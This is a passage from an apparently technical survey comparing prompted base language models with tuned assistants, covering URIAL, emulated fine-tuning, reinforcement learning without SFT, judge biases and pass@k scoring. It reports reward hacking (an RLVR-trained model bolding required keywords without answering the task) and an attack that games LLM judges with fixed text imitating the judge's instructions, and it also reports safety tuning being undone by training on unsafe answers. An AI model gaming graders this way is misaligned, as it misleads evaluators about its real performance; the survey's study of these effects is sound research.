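The prompt also did less harm to larger models' performance. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size.

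Askell and colleagues give good evidence that prompting works better in larger models, but they did not compare the prompted models with fully tuned assistants. Some of their other results suggest that tuning also works better in larger models. Models trained on ranked answers did much better on ranking tasks than models trained by imitation, and the advantage grew somewhat with model size.

They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were always present, by minimising

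KL(model with the prompt ‖ new model without it)

over a large body of text. This is a form of tuning, though it needs no example answers beyond those in the prompt. Contractors preferred the model with the real prompt, but only about 53% of the time.

The researchers expected prompting to have significant limits as a way to align models. They worried that a prompt might only get a model to imitate the honest people in its training data. Such a model could sound modest and sincere while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

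### The gap between prompted and tuned models

URIAL, the prompt with three restyled examples, beat tuning on Mistral 7B and the larger Llama 2 but not on the smaller Llama 2. This seemed to support the prediction that stronger base models need less tuning. Zhao and colleagues extended the comparison to nine pairs of models on MT-Bench, the test with one follow-up per request. The gaps below are the tuned model's score minus the prompted base model's, so a negative number means the prompted base model scored higher.

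| | Base with URIAL, average | Tuned version, average | Gap in average | First-turn gap | Second-turn gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.83 | 6.53 | 1.70 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 0.09 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 2.11 | 1.45 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 2.34 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.13 | 8.00 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
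| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 | 1.37 | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.71 | 8.52 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 2.49 | 1.00 | 3.99 |

The average scores seem to count against the prediction. GPT-4, probably the strongest base model in the table, has the largest gap. The gap for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model also grew, from 0.09 for Llama 2 to 2.34 for Llama 3.

However, most of GPT-4's gap comes from the second turn, where the base model's score fell to 5.04 from 7.96 in the first. URIAL contains no follow-up questions, and adding some raised Llama 3.1's second-turn score by more than a point, so a better prompt would probably have helped GPT-4 too. The first-turn gaps are a fairer measure of what prompting can do. They are smaller in every row, and GPT-4's is 1.00.

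The effect of model size is easiest to see within one generation, where the developer presumably tuned both sizes in much the same way. With the small Llama 2, the tuned model beat the prompted base model by 1.39 points on the first turn, but with the large one, the prompted base model was slightly ahead. In Llama 3, the tuned model's lead shrank only from 1.45 points at the small size to 1.25 at the large. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the second is small, and both come from one company's models.

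The closest comparison for the amount of training text is between the small models of those two generations. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-turn score rose by 1.09 for the prompted model and 1.15 for the tuned one, a clear improvement for both that hardly changed the gap between them.

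The evidence on better training text is even weaker. With the same prompt, the first Mistral 7B scored 6.67 on average, while the smaller Llama 2, which is about the same size, scored 4.83. Mistral has not published its training data, so the advantage may come from more text, better text or something else. The small gap of 0.18 between Mistral 7B and its tuned version is also partly due to light tuning, since the tuned version had only been through SFT.

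Tuning methods improved alongside the base models, which complicates every comparison between generations. From version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral 7B, the average gap between the tuned model and the prompted base model grew by 1.19 points, with 0.79 coming from the tuned model's higher score and 0.40 from the prompted base model's lower one. Between the two large Llamas, the tuned model's first-turn score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the prompted base model's rose only from 7.61 to 7.71. A wider gap can therefore come from better tuning and doesn't show that the newer base model is worse or harder to prompt.

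Dates don't fully explain the results, though, because the tuned GPT-4 in the table is from March 2023, before Meta released Llama 2. OpenAI may have tuned its model more thoroughly. GPT-4 was also the judge, which may have biased the scores toward its own answers.

Whether the improvement in tuning should count depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how base models are changing should hold the tuning method fixed. Someone who is deciding how to build an assistant can use the best tuning available and should compare the prompt with that. On the second question, the table gives little reason to expect tuning to become unnecessary. (URIAL's authors wrote it in 2023, so a fair comparison would also use the best current prompt.)

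### Combining a large base model with small-scale tuning

Another way around the problem is to take the effect of tuning from one model and apply it to a base model of another size. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, do this by combining the probabilities of three models at every token:

log p(combined) = log p(large base) + log p(small tuned) − log p(small base),

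followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last two terms measure how tuning changed the small model. This is the reweighting formula for RLHF again, with the change in the small model used as the reward for the large one.

In their example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which. The large base model knows the facts but might give his year of birth instead. Some invented probabilities show how the combination works:

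| | 1955 | Paris | Another city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Small tuned model | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Large base model | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Combined | 2% | 88% | 10% |

Tuning made the year one-thirtieth as probable and both cities 2.45 times as probable. Applying these factors to the large base model rules out the year without changing how strongly it favors the right city over the other.

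Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using GPT-4 to judge answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions. A large base model with the small model's tuning achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned model, along with some gain in helpfulness. A small base model with the large model's tuning improved mostly in helpfulness.

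The finding about facts agrees with the premise that knowledge comes from pretraining, but the finding about helpfulness counts against the prediction that larger base models have less to gain from tuning. In these experiments, the change from tuning a large model improved helpfulness more than the change from tuning a small one, even when the researchers added the large model's change to a small base model. Mitchell and colleagues call this scaling up fine-tuning, but they increased the size of the network being tuned, not necessarily the number of examples.

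The numbers call for caution because developers may have tuned their large and small models differently, and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of facts. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Mitchell and colleagues also tuned one small Llama 2 model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed the two effects in different proportions. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion one improved the whole range of trade-offs, so answers could be more helpful without being more harmful. The researchers still had to set the proportions when they used the stronger base model.

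Someone with a small tuned model can use this method to make a large base model behave like an assistant without changing the large model's weights. This is useful when tuning the large model would be too expensive, but the method still requires tuning the small model.

### When longer pretraining makes tuning harder

In the studies described so far, more pretraining at worst left the gap unchanged. Springer and colleagues found that it can also make the tuned model worse. They applied the same SFT to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, copies that its developers saved at different points in one pretraining run. They chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each checkpoint.

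The base model kept improving up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After SFT on Anthropic's conversation data, however, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, the last 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining did not improve the model's performance after tuning.

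Springer and colleagues suggest that this happens because longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. They trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights. The noise did steadily more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. At first the base model improved faster than the damage grew, but eventually the damage grew faster.

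They also derived the effect for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and fainter ones later. Suppose the weights are d × d matrices and the noise has variance γ². Learning one more pattern of strength σ then changes the error of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

Once σ falls below 2dγ², this is positive, so each additional pattern makes the noisy network worse. A faint pattern improves the base model only a little, but it adds another direction in which noise can degrade the network.

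A smaller learning rate limits the damage from tuning, but it can also limit what the model learns. If the best learning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, the problem disappears. This happened in some of the experiments but not in others.

The effect may be confined to fairly extreme cases. Springer and colleagues did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 430 for the larger OLMo at its last checkpoint and 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The experiments do not establish that this ratio is what matters, but if it is, the effect mainly threatens small models with very long training.

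This is not evidence that long-trained models need more tuning. If anything, it is an argument for prompting, which can't damage the weights because it doesn't change them. Springer and colleagues did not test prompting.

A related worry is that stronger models may lose the effects of tuning more easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity" and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The pretraining data act as the stiff spring and the tuning data as the loose one, so a pull on the pair mostly stretches the loose one. In their model, a small amount of new training worsens the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

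size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for both datasets.

If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the tuning data, the model would lose its fit to the tuning data about a million times as fast. The derivation assumes a particular data distribution and treats the model as if it compressed all the datasets together, whereas real models train on them one after another. The formula is therefore more useful for intuition than for prediction.

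To test the idea, Ji and colleagues tuned Llama 2 and Gemma models first on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They also ran a version with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster when trained on bad ones and ended up worse.

The researchers then compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly later. The same happened with TinyLlama as its pretraining data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues conclude that larger models, and models pretrained on more data, have a stronger tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour.

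A simpler explanation could account for part of this. Larger models tend to learn faster from any examples, so a quick decline after a few hundred unsafe answers may just show that the model learned quickly to be unsafe. Training the models on something unrelated to safety would help separate the two explanations, because only a pull towards pretraining should then make them less safe. Ji and colleagues leave measuring whether elasticity grows with size to future work.

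Under either explanation, developers who release a stronger model's weights can't assume that its safety tuning will be harder to remove. A return to pretraining behaviour would be harmless if that behaviour were good, but the toxicity of Anthropic's unprompted models suggests that adding parameters is not enough to make it good.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The best argument that stronger base models need less tuning is that they can sometimes skip a stage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that R1-Zero had no SFT and that all its rewards came from fixed rules. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. According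 to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because it had found that models may exploit one during large-scale training.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question. It makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same score for accuracy, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

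Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that succeeds some of the time. In a group of 16 answers, a 20% success rate will almost always produce at least one correct answer, while a 0.1% rate almost never will. SFT examples can get a weak model to succeed sometimes, and a strong base model may already do so. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) checked this by sampling eight answers per question from several base models, with a suitable template, and judged all the models ready for reinforcement learning.

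R1-Zero became good at reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), its answers grew longer during training, and it began to reconsider its own work with phrases such as "wait". But it was a poor assistant, and DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists poor readability and language mixing among the model's problems.

The strength of its base model let DeepSeek drop SFT for an experiment in reasoning, but DeepSeek put the missing stages back to make the finished model, R1. It started with SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. A second round of SFT used about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others for skills such as writing and role-play. That is about 800 times as many examples as LIMA used. The last stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, with rewards based on human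 preferences.

The same approach works for following exact instructions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR to base models and to tuned models from the same families. Programs checked whether each answer obeyed rules on things like length, format and required words. The team tested the trained models on IFEval and on IFBench, a new benchmark with 58 kinds of rule not seen in training, such as writing two statements for every question.

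| | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from tuned | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

Starting from a tuned model instead of a base model added only 1 to 4 points on IFEval, and the base models scored higher on the unfamiliar rules. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute those higher scores to a template that got the base models to reason before answering, so skipping SFT probably didn't itself cause them.

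These scores cover a narrow skill. The Qwen model that started from the base model won 1.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and solved 15.3% of GSM8K problems. A version of Llama 3.1 with ordinary tuning won 33.5% on AlpacaEval, and adding RLVR for following exact instructions lowered this to 21.3%.

One sample output shows how badly such training can go wrong. The task was to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit, in a response with certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never mentioned a price, which a program that only checks the rules would not penalise.

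Pyatkin and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding a reward model trained on human preferences, which brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6%, though rule-following got somewhat worse. The base models thus managed without SFT, but they still needed human preferences to give answers that people would want, and the training that replaced SFT ran for about 2,000 steps on tens of thousands of prompts.

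### What counts as a base model

All these experiments rest on the assumption that a base model has not yet been trained to be an assistant. That was safe to assume for GPT-3 and Anthropic's 2021 models, but it is doubtful for many recent models.

The most direct sign comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which tested several base models on questions with and without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with one. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, which is odd for models trained to continue text. GPT-3, by contrast, often followed a question with more questions. Qwen2.5 was probably trained on many questions followed directly by answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model".

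*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5, which was also the best of the tested models at finding correct answers. Many successes of reinforcement learning without SFT may therefore have started from a model that was already partway to being an assistant. Results for DeepSeek's own model and Llama 3.1 suggest that this head start is not essential, although they do not rule out a smaller one.

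Olmo 3's developers openly describe how they trained it. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the base model had already been trained on much the same kind of material as SFT uses during midtraining.

Assistant data can also enter the pretraining data without anyone choosing to include it. People have posted chatbots' answers on websites since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so later web crawls contain answers from tuned models. Developers also train on synthetic text, which tuned models often generate. Some of a 2026 base model's helpful manner may therefore come from tuning that another company did years earlier.

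Askell and colleagues found that larger models responded better to a prompt. That trend does not depend on any of this, because their models predate ChatGPT. A recent base model that answers well with a short prompt or none is weaker evidence for the prediction, because its developer may have moved some of the tuning into pretraining.

A proper test would involve pretraining models of several sizes on the same text, with assistants' answers removed, and then comparing a good prompt with a single tuning recipe at each size. The filtering would be difficult because most chatbot answers on the web are unlabeled. The easiest way to do it would be to use only text from before late 2022, but the models would then have no information about the years since.

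## How the choice of score changes the answer

Whether base models rank above or below their tuned versions can depend on which small grammar test is used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on choosing between "a" and "an" and between "is" and "are", where the right choice depends on words the model has yet to write. The base models were slightly better on the articles, because from 1.7 billion parameters upwards they more often wrote "an" where it was needed. The tuned models were clearly better on the verbs, because only they learned to write "is" reliably. However, the base models could do the counting that the verb test required, since they still wrote the correct number after the researchers supplied the wrong verb.

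Neither test says much about assistants, but scores for whole answers leave room for larger reversals.

### What a model judge rewards

Most of the comparisons between prompting and tuning used a language model as the judge. Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test of this kind, has 500 questions. For each question, the judge writes its own answer, then uses a five-point scale to compare the tested model's answer with one from an early GPT-4. It does this twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and a program turns the verdicts into a win rate.

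Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined what those verdicts depend on. They asked the judge for an overall preference and also for a preference on each of five criteria, without saying how much each should count. The models they compared were mostly versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with different tuning. These are the correlations between each criterion and the overall score, averaged over four judges:

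| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

One of the 8-billion-parameter models ranked above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues put this down to its verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers.

The correlations alone don't prove that style decided the verdicts. A judge that has already picked a winner may score it higher on every criterion, and a better model may be better at everything. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers took the top model's answers, made them worse in one way at a time, and measured how much of the original score each change removed.

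| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that started with a 50% win rate would fall to 43.5% if every answer contained an error, and to 2% if its tone were sarcastic. Part of the difference is that sarcasm runs through the whole answer, while one false statement is easy to miss. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger judge would probably catch more of the errors. But the win rate is just as misleading whether the judge misses errors or notices them and gives them too little weight.

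LLM judges' preferences resemble people's. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 and 0.40 with two sets of tests that have right answers. Some preference for a pleasant tone is legitimate when measuring assistant behaviour, since few people want a sarcastic assistant, but a pleasant tone is a poor measure of honesty.

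Length is a bias that researchers can partly remove. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that merely telling the same GPT-4 model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. They fitted a model of the judge's choices of roughly this form:

P(win) = σ(difference in quality + effect of length + effect of the request).

Setting the effect of length to zero and recalculating narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%. The correction does not adjust for other features of style, such as headings, lists and a friendly closing line.

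A score from an LLM judge can also be gamed. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "model" that returns the same text for every request. The text imitates the layout of the judge's instructions, which causes the judge to misidentify what it is comparing. This answer achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Nobody would write such text by accident, so the result is about deliberate attacks rather than ordinary prompts, but it shows that an answer can win without having anything to do with the question.

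This is a reasonable concern with URIAL, because its three examples imitate ChatGPT's style and GPT-4 graded the answers. Judging by the experiment with spoiled answers, URIAL would probably still have scored somewhat higher than plain examples even if its answers had been no more accurate.

This bias matters less when comparing URIAL with tuning, because tuned models write in the same style. But a judge may rate two similarly polite, tidy answers as equal when one is wrong. URIAL's near-ties with tuned models are therefore good evidence that a prompt can reproduce an assistant's style, but weaker evidence that the answers are equally reliable. The bias can also favour tuned models, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter model that outranked GPT-4.

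Feuer and colleagues propose SOS-Bench as a complement to model judges. It combines 19 existing tests with known answers, containing 152,380 items, and covers world knowledge, following instructions and safety. They report that model judges' preferences did not correlate with any of the three. They also found that the amount and variety of SFT data best predicted a high score, which is a point in favour of tuning. However, the benchmark uses world knowledge to measure honesty. They concede that honesty involves more than knowledge, and a well-informed model can still mislead people.

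### When only one model has learned the format

A program that checks answers can be much stricter than a judge about format, though it doesn't assess the quality of the prose. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has 33 tasks in which a model calls online services and reuses what they return, such as a download link or a login token. The model must copy each item exactly and use it before it expires. In one task, three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that starts with the most urgent link can begin the downloads at 0, 8 and 16 seconds and get all three files. If it leaves the 10-second link until last, that link will have expired by the time the agent tries to use it.

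All ten models listed as base models scored 0%. The tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 56.6%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models acquire this ability during tuning and that pretraining scale alone does not produce it.

The paper's appendix gives a simpler reason for the zeros. A base model has no chat template or set format for calling a tool, so it wrote ordinary text and never made a valid call. Every attempt failed before the model had a link to copy or a deadline to meet. The score correctly predicts that a base model would fail in software built for tuned models, but it gives almost no information about whether the base model could copy a link, or wait before retrying, if the prompt contained a few worked tool calls.

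In four of the nine matched pairs on Wang and colleagues' leaderboard, both models scored 0%, although they write that the tuned version scores above zero wherever a comparison is possible. Three of these pairs are Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The tuned Qwen3.5 made valid calls but gave up after one or two failures, so it got the same score as its base model, which failed for a quite different reason. DeepSeek-R1, which had been through several rounds of tuning, also scored 0%.

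Different tuning of one base model can also change the score a great deal, so a tuned model's result applies only to its particular tuning recipe. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on a shared base. These models scored 70.7%, 48.5% and 74.7%, respectively. GPT-5.1 scored lower mostly because it made errors in copying values, which GPT-5 had largely stopped making.

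One remedy is to give both models the same format. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a study of how well one model can convey a concept to another. Their models labeled texts yes or no by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. To compare base and tuned models, the researchers gave every model the same plain-text prompt, with six worked examples of three mechanical rules followed by the text to label. They tested seven pairs of models on more than a thousand criteria, with 300 texts for each criterion.

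They scored each model by how well its labels agreed with the consensus of a panel of tuned models, adjusted for the reliability of the labels. They also sorted the criteria into those that current models already convey as well as simple mechanical rules, those on which scores are still rising with capability, and those on which scores have levelled off. The last group includes many criteria about the identity of a writer or audience. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's:

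| | Already conveyed | Still rising | Levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.108 | +0.123 | +0.044 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.039 | +0.051 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Average of all seven pairs | +0.036 | +0.034 | +0.008 |

With a shared format, the tuned models still scored slightly higher on average, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored slightly higher than its tuned version on all three groups. Both had scored zero on ContractBench.

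The set-up can disadvantage both base and tuned models. The reference labels come from tuned models, so a base model loses points for any judgement that differs from theirs, even a defensible one. The prompts are plain text with worked examples, which is an unfamiliar format for a tuned model. On a set of checkable questions, the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 7-billion one in this format but better in chat format.

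Spangher and colleagues also ran three checks on whether the base models could handle the format, and only the 32-billion-parameter pair passed them all. That makes it the cleanest of the seven comparisons. But it is only one pair, the base models in its family probably saw many questions with answers during pretraining, and the task is labelling texts rather than conversation.

Smaller studies have the same problem. *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), a test of how models mix English technical terms into Chinese, compared the base and tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 32 prompts. In 28 of its 32 outputs, the base model went on to write more prompt-like text. The difference in scores was well within the margin of error, and the paper draws no general conclusion about tuning.

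Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted how often the base and tuned versions of a small Qwen3 model used certain words when asked about themselves. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. But only the tuned model received its questions in chat format, so the format may explain part of the gap.

### Whether a base model is attempting the question

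Even with a shared format, the two models may be doing different tasks, which Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound. A typical test program gives a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:" and reads only the first letter the model writes. The base model may write "C" and then continue "Is the above answer true or false?", because it is generating a longer exercise in which C is somebody's attempt. The program still records C as the model's own answer.

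They illustrate the problem with two kinds of prompt. The first reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. In the second, the middle sentence is "Sam made dinner", and nothing follows about Ann's lunch. A model can complete both by copying the name that has appeared only once and the words that came after it. This rule gives a valid conclusion for the first prompt and a fallacy for the second.

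Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models followed the copying pattern on most prompts of both kinds. Testing only the first kind would have made these models look excellent at logic. A few models, including the smallest Gemma 3 tested, departed from the pattern. They tended to do so through slips such as changing the tense or mixing up the words of the two activities (e.g. "Ann had dinner"), not by detecting the fallacy.

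The experiment is good evidence that a base model can answer correctly merely because of the wording. It doesn't show that tuning solves the problem, because Chan and colleagues tested no tuned models. Many people also commit this fallacy. The prompts contain no instruction to reason carefully and no examples of careful reasoning. Chan and colleagues accept that steering a base model at inference time could control for the confound. They are more doubtful about worked examples, since a model may copy the examples' format or mix of answers without doing the task.

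Chan and colleagues don't dispute the practical objection that developers use base models' test scores because those scores predict how good the tuned model will be. But they argue that if the score rises from 40% to 70% after tuning, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from better reasoning and how much comes from the model now consistently trying to answer.

This is a serious problem for anyone testing whether pretraining supplies the skills. It hardly matters to someone choosing a model to use, because they don't get an answer when the model writes another exam question instead, even if it could have answered.

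### One attempt or many

A test can also give a model several attempts. The score pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, averaged over the problems. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has ten problems. A tuned model solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never. Its base model solves every problem 20% of the time. (Both models are invented.)

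| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 99% | 70% |

The tuned model's pass@1 score is three times the base model's, but the base model overtakes it when each gets six attempts. Both scores are correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems it can solve at all.

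In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossing in real models. Models trained by RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently but mostly does not give it new ones, and that it can leave the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. The reweighting formula for RLHF would predict this, because training raises the probability of rewarded answers at the expense of others.

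One reply is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. A model that guesses at random among four options would score 99.7% at pass@20. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also right, and the tuned model then stayed ahead on competition mathematics at large k. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues also saw the base model overtake the tuned one in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

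Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. Their model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. The crossing therefore seems to result from common training recipes rather than from a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

The number of attempts also helps to explain some surprising results from Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* They compared eight pairs of models, with up to a trillion parameters, and gave each model 20 attempts per problem. These are the GSM8K results for two of the largest pairs:

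| | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 58% | 95% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 99% | 68% | 98% | 96% |

A trillion-parameter assistant left a third of these school problems unsolved after 20 attempts, although it solves 96% of them after seeing eight examples. The form of its answers or the way the researchers sampled them is a more likely cause than a lack of arithmetic skill.

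Munjal and colleagues sampled the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they took the most probable first tokens and completed each one greedily, so every attempt began differently. For tuned models, they drew answers at random, which can produce much the same answer many times. They left trying the better method on tuned models to future work. The experiment shows that a large base model with a good sampling method can compete with tuned models in mathematics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

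They also used MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 clinical calculations, to test whether the gains from tuning carry over to a different field. The base model scored higher than its tuned version in six of the eight pairs. Two of those six results are doubtful because the base versions of SmolLM and the small Llama 3 have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

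In all of the other six pairs, the base model led on risk calculations and diagnosis, but the tuned versions of Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 were well ahead on laboratory values. Clinical risk scores are often small whole numbers, so twenty varied attempts may include the right answer by luck. This is much less likely with a laboratory value.

Even the program that checks the answers can change the winner. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, a model has to write its answer in a mathematical notation that the grader can parse. Munjal and colleagues graded the same kind of comparison with a standard grader and with a more flexible one called Math-Verify:

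| | Standard grader: base | Standard grader: tuned | Math-Verify: base | Math-Verify: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8% | 78.0% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6% | 59.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.8% | 95.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 89.0% | 88.6% |

The Qwen3 base model's lead of almost 11 points nearly disappeared. For Kimi K2, the order of the two models reversed, but a gap of 0.4 points on 500 problems is only two problems, which is too small to show which model is better.

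A practical weakness of pass@k is that someone or something must identify the correct answer among the k answers. Automatic tests can often do this in programming, but a person who asks for advice about a lease has no such test and will read only one answer.

Karan and Du (2025) address this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which tries to get a base model's best answer without a checker and without any training. If p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer y, they sample from a distribution proportional to

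p(y)^α, with α greater than 1.

Sharpening whole answers means raising each answer's probability to a power α and rescaling, which makes likely answers more likely. Low-temperature sampling usually does this one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" 60% of the time and then has six equally likely continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 10%. It starts with "Since" the other 40% of the time and then has only one continuation. With α = 2, sharpening the first token alone raises "First" to 69%. Sharpening whole answers raises "Since" to 73%, because 0.4² is larger than six times 0.1². The method therefore favours openings that lead to one likely answer over openings that lead to many unlikely ones.

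No program can compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the version to which the base model assigns a higher probability. With this method, the base model scored close to its reinforcement-learning-trained version on Math-500 and higher on a programming test. Its answers were also more varied than the trained model's, so further attempts continued to help.

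This is probably the strongest evidence that decoding can replace one kind of tuning, because it improves single answers and needs no tuned model at any stage. However, the model has to generate several times as much text for each answer. The main results also come from Qwen2.5 models, which answer questions suspiciously well without a template. And the method only works if the base model already assigns high probability to the right answer. That is plausible for mathematics, but a base model can also assign high probability to a rude or dangerous continuation.

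### When variety counts

None of these scores rewards variation between answers, though for some purposes variation is the goal. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested models on tasks that require unpredictability, and base models consistently did better than their tuned versions.

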